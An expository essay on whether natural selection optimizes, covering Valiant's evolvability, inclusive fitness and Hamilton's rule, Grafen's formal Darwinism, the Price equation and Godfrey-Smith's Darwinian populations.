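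Yudkowsky's measure is easier to apply to selection than to a missile, because we know which options selection could have tried. A missile follows only one path, so we have to imagine what else might have happened.

Natural selection is clearly selection in Demski's sense, since many variants exist and some leave more copies than others. It also has much in common with control. Every ancestor in a lineage had to survive long enough to reproduce, whereas an engineer can run a training program through a million poor designs and use only the last. In Demski's standard case of selection, trying one option also does not change how good the next one is. But when organisms play a prisoner's dilemma, the spread of defectors changes how many offspring every organism can expect.

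Many of the organisms that selection produces are controllers, which correct their course as they go. A swimming bacterium adjusts its single path through the water by tumbling, while selection depends on differences in how many descendants many bacteria leave. Nothing in a species detects that it is heading for extinction and changes its course, but calling both processes optimization makes it easy to assume that something does.

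### Selection as a kind of learning

The formula for a type's new share, *pᵢwᵢ*/*w̄*, has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. In Bayes' rule, *pᵢ* is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, *wᵢ* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and *w̄* is the overall probability of the evidence. If two hypotheses start out equally probable and the evidence is twice as likely under the second, their new probabilities are one third and two thirds. Two equally common types with fitness 1 and 2 end up with the same shares after selection.

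The match is exact in this simple case, but it leaves out much of evolution. Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis from zero, so it has nothing that corresponds to mutation. The comparison also becomes strange when fitness depends on frequency, because the strength of the evidence for a hypothesis would depend on how firmly one already believed it. And a type spreads because it leaves more copies, whether or not it is more accurate about anything.

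Frank sees a parallel between natural selection and gradient descent, the usual method for training AI models. Gradient descent estimates how much a small change in each weight would improve the score if the other weights stayed the same, then adjusts all the weights together. Fisher's theorem similarly treats each gene's average effect as fixed while gene frequencies change. In both cases, interactions among weights or genes can make the result worse than the separate estimates suggest. Frank thinks this approach still works well enough to explain much of the success of evolution and AI.

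Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asks which abilities selection could produce in a realistic time. In his model, an organism meets various combinations of *n* yes-or-no conditions, such as whether certain proteins are present in its cells. A rule gives the best response to each combination, for instance whether to make another protein. An organism scores +1 for each best response and −1 for any other, and selection depends only on its average score. A rule is evolvable if a population can get close to it from any starting point, with numbers of organisms and generations that grow no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², rather than exponentially, like 2ⁿ.

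Suppose the best rule is "make the protein if proteins 1 and 4 are both present", and each protein is present half the time, independently of the others. An organism that always makes the protein is right a quarter of the time and scores −0.5. One that makes it whenever protein 1 is present is right three quarters of the time and scores +0.5. One that makes it only when both are present scores +1. Each step raises the score, and only about *n*² small changes are possible at any point. Valiant proves that all rules of this kind are evolvable under these conditions.

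Now suppose the protein is useful only when an odd number of proteins from a certain group are present. An organism that uses the wrong group is right exactly half the time and scores 0, even if its group differs from the right one by a single protein, so selection cannot favour organisms for being nearly right. With 20 proteins there are about a million possible groups, and the number doubles with each further protein. Valiant shows that such rules are not evolvable. A learner that could examine individual cases could work out the group by algebra, but selection in this model is a weaker kind of learning because it uses only the total score.

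Valiant suggests that evolution consists of many stages, each with a target that the environment and earlier stages have made reachable. The targets are part of the biologist's description of the process, and nothing in the population has to represent them.

Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022) go much further in *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning*, proposing that every evolving system, living or not, minimizes a loss function, the machine-learning term for a measure of error that training reduces. They also explain why the process might never settle on one best design. Traits that help at one level of organization often do harm at another, as when a cell that divides as fast as possible harms the body. These conflicts leave many local optima, none of them much better than the others.

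These conflicts are real, but Vanchurin and colleagues assume that the loss function exists rather than deriving it from how populations change. In the prisoner's dilemma, the loss cannot be low average fitness, because selection lowers average fitness. It could be the number of cooperators, which always falls, but calling that number an error adds nothing to the fact that cooperators leave fewer offspring. We can describe almost any process that moves in one direction as minimizing something, so the description is useful only if we can identify the quantity without first watching what happens.

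### Peaks too far away to reach

A population on a fixed fitness landscape may not reach even a low peak quickly. Biologists used to assume it would, but Artem Kaznatcheev showed in 2019 that on some landscapes with only one peak and no valleys to cross, a population that moves by one beneficial mutation at a time cannot reach the peak in any feasible time. The uphill route can be extremely long because whether a mutation helps can depend on which other mutations are already present.

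Suppose the route doubles in length with every two genes in the landscape. With 100 genes, it would have about 2⁵⁰ steps, or a million billion. Bacteria that completed one step every half hour would need more than 60 billion years, several times the age of the universe.

On some even harder landscapes, where two mutations can each be harmful alone but helpful together, no evolutionary process could reliably find even a local peak in a feasible time. This includes processes that sometimes move to lower fitness. The result depends on a conjecture about the difficulty of search problems, which most computer scientists accept.

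Kaznatcheev's results concern the worst cases, and he left open how common such landscapes are in nature. In Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli*, the bacteria were still becoming fitter after 50,000 generations in a nearly constant environment, and a curve with no upper limit fitted their progress better than one that levels off. One would expect this if the peak were too far away to reach, but the bacteria may simply have had many small improvements left to find.

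## Do organisms act as if they were maximizing fitness?

Female rats kill their malformed pups. A biologist might say that a mother knows these pups won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on them. The biologist means that ancestral females who killed such pups raised more healthy ones, so selection favoured the habit. The rat need not have thought about it. As Okasha points out, the biologist has described the behaviour's function as the animal's goal.

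Biologists often treat a whole organism as if fitness were its final goal, and finding food, attracting mates and raising young were means to that goal. They do this even for organisms without brains. Wilson's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's 2018 book of the same name, gives the example of a cactus whose "strategy" for surviving among plant-eaters is to grow spines.

Worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers, as if they wanted the queen's young to be reared instead. Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, for it to want this. Animals pursue proxy goals, so a bee need not represent fitness at all. But we can still ask whether its traits fit together as they would if it were trying to maximize its fitness.

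### Organisms and Mother Nature

Okasha's book distinguishes two kinds of "agential thinking", one that treats the organism as the agent and another that treats natural selection itself as the agent. *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit, 2021) illustrates the second kind with the idea that "Mother Nature" chooses the best traits and discards the worst. According to Wilson, Okasha thinks the first kind is often justified, while the second often goes too far and causes confusion.

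Organisms can act as if they were maximizing their own fitness even when selection does not maximize the population's average fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma, each defector looks like a competent agent pursuing its own fitness, but selection lowers average fitness, which would be strange if selection were itself an agent trying to produce fit organisms.

### Helping relatives

An organism that wanted only to have as many offspring as possible would not give any up to help a sibling. Yet many animals do help relatives at a cost to themselves. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how selection could favour this. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes its carriers help can spread through the extra offspring of the relatives they help. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when

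*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Roughly, *r* is the chance that the recipient has inherited the same copy of a gene from a shared ancestor. For full siblings it is 1/2.

Suppose an animal gives up one offspring and its full sibling has three more as a result. Then *rb* is 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours the help. Counting copies of a rare gene for helping gives the same answer. The lost offspring would have had a 1/2 chance of inheriting the gene from the helper, so the average loss is half a copy. The sibling has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene and passes it to half its young, so the three extra offspring carry 0.75 copies on average. If the two were half-siblings, *r* would be 1/4 and the same help would reduce the number of copies.

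Hamilton also proposed a quantity that organisms might seem to maximize, called inclusive fitness. It is the number of an organism's own offspring, minus any that result from others' help, plus the effects of its actions on other organisms' offspring, each multiplied by relatedness. In the example, helping raises inclusive fitness by 1.5 − 1, or 0.5. Subtracting the offspring that result from help avoids counting them for both the parent and the helper.

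According to Paternotte (2020), the idea that organisms maximize inclusive fitness is probably the most widely believed maximization claim in evolutionary theory. This idea goes further than Hamilton's rule, which concerns only whether a gene will spread.

### Grafen's formal Darwinism

Alan Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project is an attempt to give the idea of organisms as maximizers a mathematical basis. In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* (Grafen, 2008), he explains that many field biologists have assumed since the 1970s that selection leads organisms to act more or less as if they were maximizing fitness. Most mathematical geneticists thought that no useful version of this claim was true.

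Grafen thinks the two groups meant different things. The geneticists asked whether a population's mean fitness always rises, which it doesn't. The field biologists asked whether an individual could have done better with a different phenotype, or set of observable traits, within the limits of what its body can do.

The project connects two pieces of mathematics. One is an equation due to George Price for the change in a gene's frequency:

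Δ*p* = Cov(*wᵢ*, *pᵢ*)/*w̄*.

Here *pᵢ* is the frequency of the gene within individual *i*, *wᵢ* is that individual's reproductive success, and *w̄* is the average success. The covariance is positive if individuals with more copies of the gene tend to reproduce more. The other piece is an optimization programme, a tool from economics that consists of a set of options, here phenotypes, and a quantity to maximize.

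To link them, Grafen uses two special terms. There is "scope for selection" if some possible gene would change in frequency, and "potential for selection" if some available phenotype would spread once it appeared. Birch sets out four links:

- if every organism has the best available phenotype, there is neither scope nor potential for selection;
- if all organisms fall short of the best by the same amount, there is potential but no scope;
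- if organisms differ in fitness, there is scope, and the change in each gene's frequency depends on its covariance with fitness;
- if there is neither scope nor potential, every organism has the best available phenotype.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation and that parents pass on their genes fairly. They also assume that all organisms face the same problem. Lightning may kill one and spare another, but each must have had the same chance of being struck. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, extended the links to social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity to maximize. This version also assumes that the effects of different actions add up, and that fitness does not depend on how common each type is. He acknowledges that the first of these two assumptions is not realistic in general.

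In *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (2002), Grafen had described such links as "a secure logical foundation" for the principle that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximizing fitness. Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they support the principle. When the sickle version of the gene has reached its stable frequency, most people still lack the best combination. This is consistent with the links, because "possible" genes include ones that nobody carries. A gene that protected all its carriers from malaria without making anyone ill would spread, so there is scope for selection even though no actual gene is changing in frequency.

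Conversely, if everyone has exactly one sickle copy, everyone has the best available phenotype, and there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But if people mate at random, half of the next generation will have either no sickle copies or two. Having neither scope nor potential is therefore not the same as being stable, and stability is what field biologists care about.

Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, add that the links between selection and optimality would hold even in a world where the available phenotypes hardly differed, or where genetics usually kept the best one from taking over. Field biologists who assume that organisms are well designed are assuming that our world is not like that. This may well be a reasonable assumption, but the evidence for it is the success of research based on it.

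One way to defend the bet is to appeal to mutation. In 1996 Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. Genetic obstacles may hold the population at a poor phenotype for a while, but eventually a mutation overcomes them. At the final stop, every organism responds as well as it can to what the others do. Birch replies that this works only if the environment stays the same for long enough, which theory alone cannot guarantee. Hammerstein's argument also can't be used to defend Grafen's links, because they assume that there is no mutation.

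In *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), a reply to commentators, Grafen admitted to some overselling and left open whether an optimization programme is the right way to represent design. Birch suggests instead starting from a trait that biologists have found to be close to the best available, asking which special conditions let selection produce it, and testing whether those conditions held.

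### When the effects of helping don't add up

*Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016) examines what organisms seem to maximize in a simple game. Asexual organisms meet in pairs, and each either helps its partner or refuses. Helpers are more likely than refusers to be paired with a helper, and *r* is the difference between the two probabilities. Okasha and Martens define inclusive fitness as an organism's own payoff plus *r* times its partner's. This definition counts some offspring twice, but when effects are additive it leads to the same choices as Hamilton's.

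If the effects are additive, then with the earlier figures of *r* = 1/2, *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, helping gives 0.5 more inclusive fitness than refusing, whatever the partner does. Selection also favours helpers until they replace non-helpers, so organisms end up acting as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness.

Now suppose two helpers get in each other's way, so that each has 0.4 fewer offspring than the sum of the separate effects. The table shows how one player's number of offspring changes from normal, except in the last column, which shows a quantity Grafen suggested in 1979.

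| Partner | Player | Own offspring | Inclusive fitness | Grafen's 1979 quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Helps | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Helps | Refuses | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Refuses | Helps | −1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Refuses | Refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A player trying to maximize inclusive fitness would now refuse to help a partner who always helps. Two such players would settle on helping five times in six. But selection still makes helpers take over completely. When refusers are rare, nearly every helper has a helping partner and gains 1.6 offspring, while a refuser has one only half the time and so gains 1.5 on average.

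The 1979 quantity gives the right answer. It is a weighted average of what the player would get if its partner made the same choice (weight *r*) and what it gets from the partner's actual choice (weight 1 − *r*). By this measure, helping is always better. Okasha and Martens prove that the quantity matches the results of selection throughout their model, whether two helpers hinder each other or do better together. So either quantity describes the organisms' apparent goal if effects are additive, but otherwise inclusive fitness, as Okasha and Martens define it, can fail to describe that goal.

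Hamilton's rule may still hold in such cases, depending on what "cost" and "benefit" mean. As *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* explains, the rule always holds if they are calculated as statistical averages across the population, as some biologists do. Others calculate what would change if one individual switched from refusing to helping, and then the rule holds only if that change doesn't depend on what others do. But the averages can shift as helpers become more common. Okasha and Martens argue that the averages cannot define an organism's goal, because saying that organisms pursue a goal explains little if the goal can change with the population.

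This is a good reason to be careful with inclusive fitness, but not to give it up. Grafen notes that when effects on fitness are small, treating them as additive is a reasonable approximation. Okasha and Martens leave open whether the 1979 quantity would work for larger groups or more realistic genetics.

### Unity of purpose

Even if biologists agreed on what organisms maximize, an organism's traits might not all serve the same end. Okasha argues that we assume they do when we move from saying that a meerkat's alarm call has a function to saying that the meerkat itself "wants" to warn its companions. He calls this assumption "unity of purpose", meaning that the organism's traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, its fitness.

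He imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any of her pups that lack a copy of it. Such a gene could spread, although selection would favour genes elsewhere in the genome that suppressed it. The mouse might look much like the rat that kills her malformed pups. But the mouse kills healthy pups, so we can't explain her behaviour as an attempt to leave surviving offspring.

Something similar happens in the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Normally, half of a male's sperm carry his X chromosome and half his Y. Some X chromosomes have genes that stop Y-bearing sperm from forming, so a male with one of them makes far fewer sperm and has only daughters. An ordinary X reaches half of a male's offspring, while this one reaches all of them, so it leaves more copies than an ordinary X as long as he has more than half the usual number of offspring. Biologists call this meiotic drive. A biologist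 who assumed that the lack of Y-bearing sperm helps the male reproduce, as his courtship does, would misunderstand why those sperm are missing.

Even in a healthy body, the same act can also help some genes spread and hinder others. Suppose a woman gives up one child so that her brother can have three more, on average half of them girls. Grafen's relatedness figures for human siblings imply that the effect on a rare gene depends on where it is in her genome.

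| Location of the gene in the sister | Expected copies lost | Expected copies gained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chromosomes | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| X chromosome | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Mitochondria | 1 | 0 |

Selection would favour this help if the gene behind it were on an ordinary chromosome, but not if it were on the X chromosome, which brothers pass only to their daughters. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, have a few genes of their own, which only mothers pass on. Egbert Leigh called the genome a "parliament of genes" in 1971. Grafen expects the ordinary chromosomes to determine the outcome of most conflicts because they hold far more genes and complicated organs need many genes working together.

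Bodies also have ways of suppressing such conflicts. When they make eggs and sperm, each chromosome usually has a fair chance of being passed on. Mitochondria usually come from one parent, and damaged cells often destroy themselves. Okasha thinks we can usually treat organisms as agents because these mechanisms work so well.

Cancer occurs when some of the body's controls on its cells fail. The cells of a body start with nearly identical genes, so selection does little to favour competition between them until mutations make them different. Cells that divide faster or don't respond to signals to die then leave more descendants, even if they kill the patient. But most tumours die with the patient, so they rarely evolve over many bodies. A person with cancer therefore still looks like one agent with a disease.

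Parasites can do more to divide an organism because their lineages continue from host to host. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The ant forages for its own benefit, but its climbing benefits the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle.

The same test applies to an insect colony as a whole. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so most workers are half-sisters. A worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to a half-sister's sons, which helps explain why workers eat one another's eggs. Workers therefore gain little by laying, and the colony acts much like a single organism. Okasha accepts groups as agents only when they are this united. But in stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, far more larvae develop into queens than the colony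 can use, and workers kill most of them.

Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees, and that people often have conflicting aims but still count as agents. His example is plants whose mitochondrial genes prevent them from making pollen. Okasha treats this as a goal of the genes rather than the plant, but Wilson thinks one could equally say that the plant has decided to put up with it. Wilson is right that there is no sharp cut-off, but his description doesn't explain why the sterility evolved, which is explained by how mitochondria are inherited.

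### Literal truth, useful tool or mistake?

The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that many nonhuman things, including neurons, literally have some of the psychological states that scientists attribute to them. But even if a honeybee does want something, it probably wants something it can detect, such as the removal of an egg with the wrong smell. That would not mean the bee wants the queen's sons to be reared, let alone that it wants to maximize its inclusive fitness.

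Gardner (2019) takes a more modest view in the title of his paper, *The agent concept is a scientific tool*. Okasha also thinks the concept is a useful tool, because most of an organism's traits contribute to the same end, which a list of their separate functions would miss. The concept can also suggest experiments. For example, if the rat kills malformed pups to save resources, one might expect her to spare more of the doubtful cases when food is plentiful.

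The idea can also mislead people into confusing the evolutionary reason for a behaviour with the mechanism that produces it. Godfrey-Smith, who is especially critical of treating genes as agents, links it to a wider tendency that Richard Francis calls "Darwinian paranoia".

The strongest case is for treating fitness maximization as a useful tool, but that case holds only where an organism's traits mostly serve one end and biologists have good reason to think selection could find something close to the best option. The drive in fruit flies fails the first condition, and sickle-cell disease fails the second.

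### Organisms as causes of evolution

In *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015), the philosopher Denis Walsh argues that the agency of organisms is a cause of evolution as well as a result of it. He thinks standard theory treats organisms as passive objects that genes build and environments sort. In his view, organisms really pursue goals and respond to their surroundings as opportunities or obstacles. If a mutation or a new environment disrupts an organism's development, the organism often adjusts in a way that keeps it alive. New forms are therefore more likely to be useful than they would be if mutation alone determined them. Walsh sees changes in gene frequencies as largely a consequence of what individual organisms do.

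Biologists who emphasize such flexibility often cite a goat that was born in the Netherlands without usable forelegs and learned to hop on its hind legs. After it died in the 1940s, the anatomist E. J. Slijper found that its bones and muscles had developed unusual shapes that suited hopping. These changes did not each require their own mutation. The goat is evidence of flexibility but not of evolution, because no line of two-legged goats descended from it.

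One objection to Walsh is that selection probably explains why bones and muscles adjust so usefully. Walsh could reply that selection needs organisms that can already keep themselves alive and reproduce, so it can't explain all of their agency. That may be true of some very simple kinds of self-maintenance, but it is much less convincing for a goat's skeleton, which selection has shaped over a long history.

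What organisms do can affect evolution, as learning did in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, even if selection produced their ability to do it. Walsh's view would be more important if the Baldwin effect, in which a learned trait becomes innate, were known to be common in nature.

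## What selection needs in order to build complex adaptations

Selection took a very long time to shape a goat's skeleton, and most episodes of selection produce nothing as complex. One strain of bacteria replaces another because it divides a little faster, and no further adaptation may follow. Biologists have often tried to list the conditions a population must meet to evolve by natural selection. The lists are short, and a population can meet all the conditions without ever producing anything complicated.

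### Lewontin's three conditions

The best-known list is by the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who wrote in *The Units of Selection* (1970) that a population will evolve as long as:

- its members differ in form, physiology or behaviour;
- the different types survive and reproduce at different rates; and
- fitness is heritable, so that parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do the same.

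The conditions on the list can be met without genes, scarcity or cells. Lewontin notes that cultural inheritance would also work. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still becomes more common. Lewontin also describes experiments in which Spiegelman and colleagues added a single RNA molecule to a mixture of its building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. Copying errors produced variants, and those that were copied faster took over. In the presence of a chemical that interferes with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double, while a resistant variant took 2.0.

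In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) collects exceptions to this list and to later versions of it. Some populations evolve without meeting the conditions. Suppose tall animals leave more young than short ones in one generation, height is heritable, and height doesn't affect the number of young in the next generation. The second generation will be taller on average than the first, even though fitness was not heritable.

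Lewontin's 1980 version avoids this problem by requiring heritable traits instead of heritable fitness. But it also requires different types to leave different numbers of offspring, which excludes evolution among types that differ only in how fast they reproduce. Suppose every cell divides into exactly two offspring, type A after one day and type B after two. After ten days, each original A has 1,024 descendants and each original B has 32. If the types began equally common, A now makes up 97% of the population. This is the same situation as the two strains in broth, which the 1970 list allowed because it referred to rates.

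Other populations meet the conditions but do not evolve. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of Godfrey-Smith's textbook on the philosophy of biology, adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. Two large animals and two small ones reproduce asexually. The large ones leave three offspring between them, and the small ones leave one. If one of the large animals' offspring is small and the others resemble their parents, the new generation again has two large animals and two small ones. The animals vary, size is heritable to some degree, and large animals reproduce more, but the mix of sizes stays the same. If the pattern continues, even fitness is heritable, because large animals have mostly large young, which also reproduce more.

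That example requires a bias in inheritance to cancel selection exactly, but Godfrey-Smith has another that needs no such coincidence. Suppose that height depends on a gene with two versions, that animals with one copy of each are of medium height, and that medium height is best. Like the sickle-cell gene, this gene settles at a stable frequency. Tall parents still tend to have taller young than short parents do, and medium animals still leave the most young, but average height stays the same. The 1970 list handles this case correctly because, as Lewontin himself pointed out, fitness is not heritable once the population has settled. The 1980 list gets this case wrong, although it handles the earlier one correctly and the 1970 list does not.

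Godfrey-Smith concludes that a short list of conditions can either predict change in a simplified population or cover all the real cases, but not both. To cover the real cases, he describes evolution by natural selection as change due to inherited variation that causes differences in how much individuals reproduce. A trait can accompany these differences without causing them. For example, tall animals might leave more young by luck, or because they happen to resist disease better. In both cases, average height would rise without selection acting on height.

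### The Price equation

In the example of the four animals, selection and inheritance have opposite effects. George Price found an equation that separates these effects. The version Grafen uses tracks the frequency of a gene and assumes that parents are equally likely to pass on each copy of a gene they carry. The full version applies to any measurable trait, even one that is inherited unreliably.

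Suppose there are *N* parents. Parent *i* has a trait value *zᵢ* and a relative fitness *wᵢ*, which is its number of offspring divided by the average number. The average of all the *wᵢ* is therefore 1. Its offspring have an average trait value of *zᵢ* + *dᵢ*, where *dᵢ* is the change that occurs in copying. Each parent counts towards the next generation in proportion to its fitness, so the new mean is

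*z̄*′ = (1/*N*) Σ *wᵢ*(*zᵢ* + *dᵢ*).

Subtracting the parents' mean, *z̄*, gives

*z̄*′ − *z̄* = [(1/*N*) Σ *wᵢzᵢ* − *z̄*] + (1/*N*) Σ *wᵢdᵢ*.

The expression in square brackets is the average of the products *wᵢzᵢ* minus the product of the two averages, since the average fitness is 1. This is the definition of a covariance. So

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*wd*),

where E stands for an average over the parents. In words, the change in the mean is the tendency of fitter parents to have higher trait values, plus the average change between parent and offspring, in which parents with more offspring count for more.

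If two parents have trait values of 1 and 3 and leave 1 and 3 offspring respectively, the average number of offspring is 2, so their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5. The covariance between relative fitness and trait value is (0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 3)/2 − 2, or 0.5. If copying is perfect, the second term of the Price equation is zero and the mean trait value rises from 2 to 2.5. Counting directly gives the same mean, since the offspring have values of 1, 3, 3 and 3.

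Suppose instead that each offspring of the better parent has a value 2/3 lower than its parent's. The second term is then (1.5 × −2/3)/2, or −0.5, which cancels the gain. The offspring have values of 1, 2⅓, 2⅓ and 2⅓, so the mean is still 2, even though the better parent leaves three times as many offspring as the other parent and they have higher values.

It seems natural to say that selection contributed +0.5 here and inheritance −0.5. But Okasha prefers to divide the change differently, as Godfrey-Smith explains. For Okasha, the basic requirement is that fitter parents have offspring with higher values, whatever the parents' own values are. If *z*′ stands for the average value of a parent's offspring, the equation becomes

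Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*′) + E(*d*).

In the example, the two terms are now +1/3 and −1/3. The amounts have changed because the parent whose copies deteriorate also has the most copies. This overlap contributes −1/6, which one can count under either selection or inheritance. Godfrey-Smith thinks neither choice is better in principle. But he rejects Okasha's basic requirement, because a population could meet it even if all the parents had the same trait value, and selection cannot act on a trait that doesn't vary.

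The Price equation is always true because it is an accounting identity. The covariance between height and number of offspring is the same whether tall parents left more offspring because of their height or by luck. Using the equation requires knowing how many offspring each parent left and what those offspring were like, so it does not in general predict what will happen a few generations later.

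### Explaining what is common and explaining what is new

Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation both concern changes in a population that already contains variation. In 1906 Hugo de Vries, a founder of genetics, argued that selection explains only such changes. He called it "only a sieve", which removes the unfit after something else has produced the variants.

*Evolution and Natural Selection* distinguishes two kinds of explanation. A distribution explanation takes a set of types for granted and accounts for how common each one is. An origin explanation accounts for how a population came to contain a type at all. Nearly everyone agrees that selection can explain distributions, but it may seem that only mutation and the mixing of genes through sex can explain origins.

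But selection affects what mutation can produce. Suppose ten animals in a population of a million carry a set of genes, X, that is one mutation short of a working eye. Each newborn carrier has one chance in ten million of having the missing mutation, so an eye would appear about once in a million generations. If X is useful for some other reason and spreads to the whole population, an eye would appear about once in ten generations. The mutation is no more likely in any one animal, but it would now complete an eye in a hundred thousand times as many animals. The researcher who selected bacteria for streptomycin resistance before looking for the histidine mutation relied on the same effect.

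Creating an eye takes both mutation and selection. Mutation alone would almost never produce one, and selection alone can only keep what is already there. Selection can make a trait more likely to appear only if the trait needs several changes. If a single mutation could produce the trait in any animal, whatever its other genes, selection would not make it more likely to appear.

Selection makes the evolution of eyes more likely only if it increases the number of animals carrying X, a mutation that eyes build on, and not just their share of the population. If ten animals carried X and a disease killed all the others, every survivor would have X, but an eye would be no more likely, because there would still be only ten animals in which the next mutation could occur. By contrast, when rabbits multiplied rapidly in Australia, many of the less fit ones multiplied too, and every type had more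 chances to mutate. Selection both removes less fit types and multiplies fitter ones, and new designs come partly from the multiplying.

Selection can make a trait more common even if offspring resemble their parents only slightly more than they resemble other members of the population. Building something as complicated as an eye requires much more accurate inheritance, because the population has to keep each improvement until the next one arises. Suppose that a design depends on 100 separate inherited instructions. If each has a 99% chance of passing to an offspring correctly, only 37% of offspring receive the whole design. Raising that chance to 99.99% raises the share to 99%. Above a certain error rate, called the error threshold, copying errors destroy a design faster than selection can restore it.

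Selection also needs a series of small steps that each improve fitness. Nilsson and Pelger's model of how eyes evolved assumes that every small gain in sharpness brings a small gain in fitness. Valiant describes rules that depend on whether the number of certain proteins is odd, and for these, an organism whose rule is nearly right does no better than one whose rule is completely wrong. Selection can still change how common these organisms are if they differ in other ways, but it can't lead them to the right rule.

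### Darwinian populations

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) responds to these differences by giving up the search for one perfect list. He calls any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection a Darwinian population. Marginal cases only partly meet the conditions, minimal cases meet roughly Lewontin's conditions, and in paradigm cases selection can build complex adaptations. Five features help determine where a population falls between these extremes.

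| Feature | What it means | What happens when it is low |
|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity (*H*) | Offspring closely resemble their parents | Improvements disappear before others can build on them |
| Abundance of variation (*V*) | The population contains many differences | Selection has little to act on |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape (*C*) | Similar organisms have similar fitness | The population gets stuck with poor designs |
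| Dependence on intrinsic traits (*S*) | Success depends on what an organism is like, rather than where it happens to be | Most change is drift |
| Competition (*α*) | One member's success reduces the others' chances | A better type need not displace the rest |

Inheritance must have high but not perfect fidelity, since perfect copying would produce no new variants. Most of the measures in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* are rough, and they come in degrees. A population in which luck matters more has lower values of *S*, the degree to which differences in reproduction depend on organisms' intrinsic features, and *C*, the degree to which similar organisms have similar fitness. This differs from the common practice among biologists of treating drift and selection as rival forces, and Burian approves of the change in his review of the book.

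Competition belongs on the list, even though Lewontin's bacteria evolved in an excess of broth. When resources are scarce, an organism that leaves more offspring usually leaves less room for others, so a small advantage affects the whole population. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) also treats competition over reproduction as a core feature of paradigm cases. Competition is hard to measure, however, and a forest can be partly one population and partly many. In Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues' reviews of the book (2011), the philosopher Kim Sterelny points out that a tree competes with its neighbours, and they with theirs, but two trees a kilometre apart hardly affect each other.

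Sterelny also doubts that intrinsic traits matter as much as Godfrey-Smith thinks. Godfrey-Smith's example is possums, which are often born close to where their parents were born. If some places are safer than others, more of the population will come to live in them. Location is then heritable and affects fitness, but selection on it only changes where possums live and doesn't produce a new kind of possum. Sterelny replies that many useful traits are hard to classify as intrinsic or not, such as a rat's food preferences, which depend on its genes, its mother and its early experience. This is a fair objection to drawing a sharp line, but selection on location still isn't a good way to build complex organs such as eyes.

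Godfrey-Smith and Sterelny disagree less about copying than they seem to, because Godfrey-Smith is describing what a population needs to evolve at all, while Sterelny is describing what it needs to evolve something complex. Biologists who follow Richard Dawkins hold that evolution needs replicators, which pass on their structure almost exactly, as genes do. Godfrey-Smith answers that average height can evolve even if no two individuals ever have the same height. Sterelny accepts this, but argues that complex adaptations need high-fidelity inheritance, and that all feasible forms of it depend on replication somewhere. For example, people can pass on complicated skills accurately without copying them exactly, but only because gene replication helped to build their minds.

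### Bacteria, body cells, aspens, herds and stories

Bacteria in a dish are close to a paradigm case of a population in which selection can build complex adaptations. They copy their DNA accurately, mutations provide variety, they often compete for food, and their success depends heavily on their own enzymes and membranes.

The cells of a human body also descend from one another and vary. Godfrey-Smith estimates that each cell division introduces about 1.8 single-letter changes in the DNA, so two cells whose common ancestor lived 40 divisions ago would differ in about 144 places, most of them in DNA that does not code for proteins. But a cell can contribute to the next human generation only if it belongs to the line that makes eggs or sperm, which depends mainly on where it was in the embryo. A liver cell that divides unusually well leaves no descendants after the body dies. Body cells are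 a marginal case of natural selection, mainly because their success depends so little on their intrinsic traits.

For collections such as bodies, groves and herds, one also has to decide what counts as reproduction, and Godfrey-Smith uses three further measures for this. The bottleneck (*B*) is a narrow stage, such as a single cell, from which each new collection grows. The germ line (*G*) is the specialization of some members for reproduction. Integration (*I*) is the extent to which the parts depend on one another and divide the work. A bottleneck matters to selection because growth starts again from it, so a mutation in a fertilized egg reaches every cell of the animal and can alter its whole development. The same mutation in one adult cell usually changes very little.

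| Collection | Bottleneck | Germ line | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human body | One cell | Separate from early in life | High |
| Oak | One cell | Much less separate | High |
| *Volvox carteri*, a colony of algae | One cell | Some cells specialize in reproduction | Moderate |
| New aspen trunk | Partial, since it grows from a root | Much less separate | High |
| Slime mould | None, since many cells gather | Partial | Moderate |
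| Buffalo herd | None | None | Low |

These entries mostly follow Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, though some are rough readings of his comparisons.

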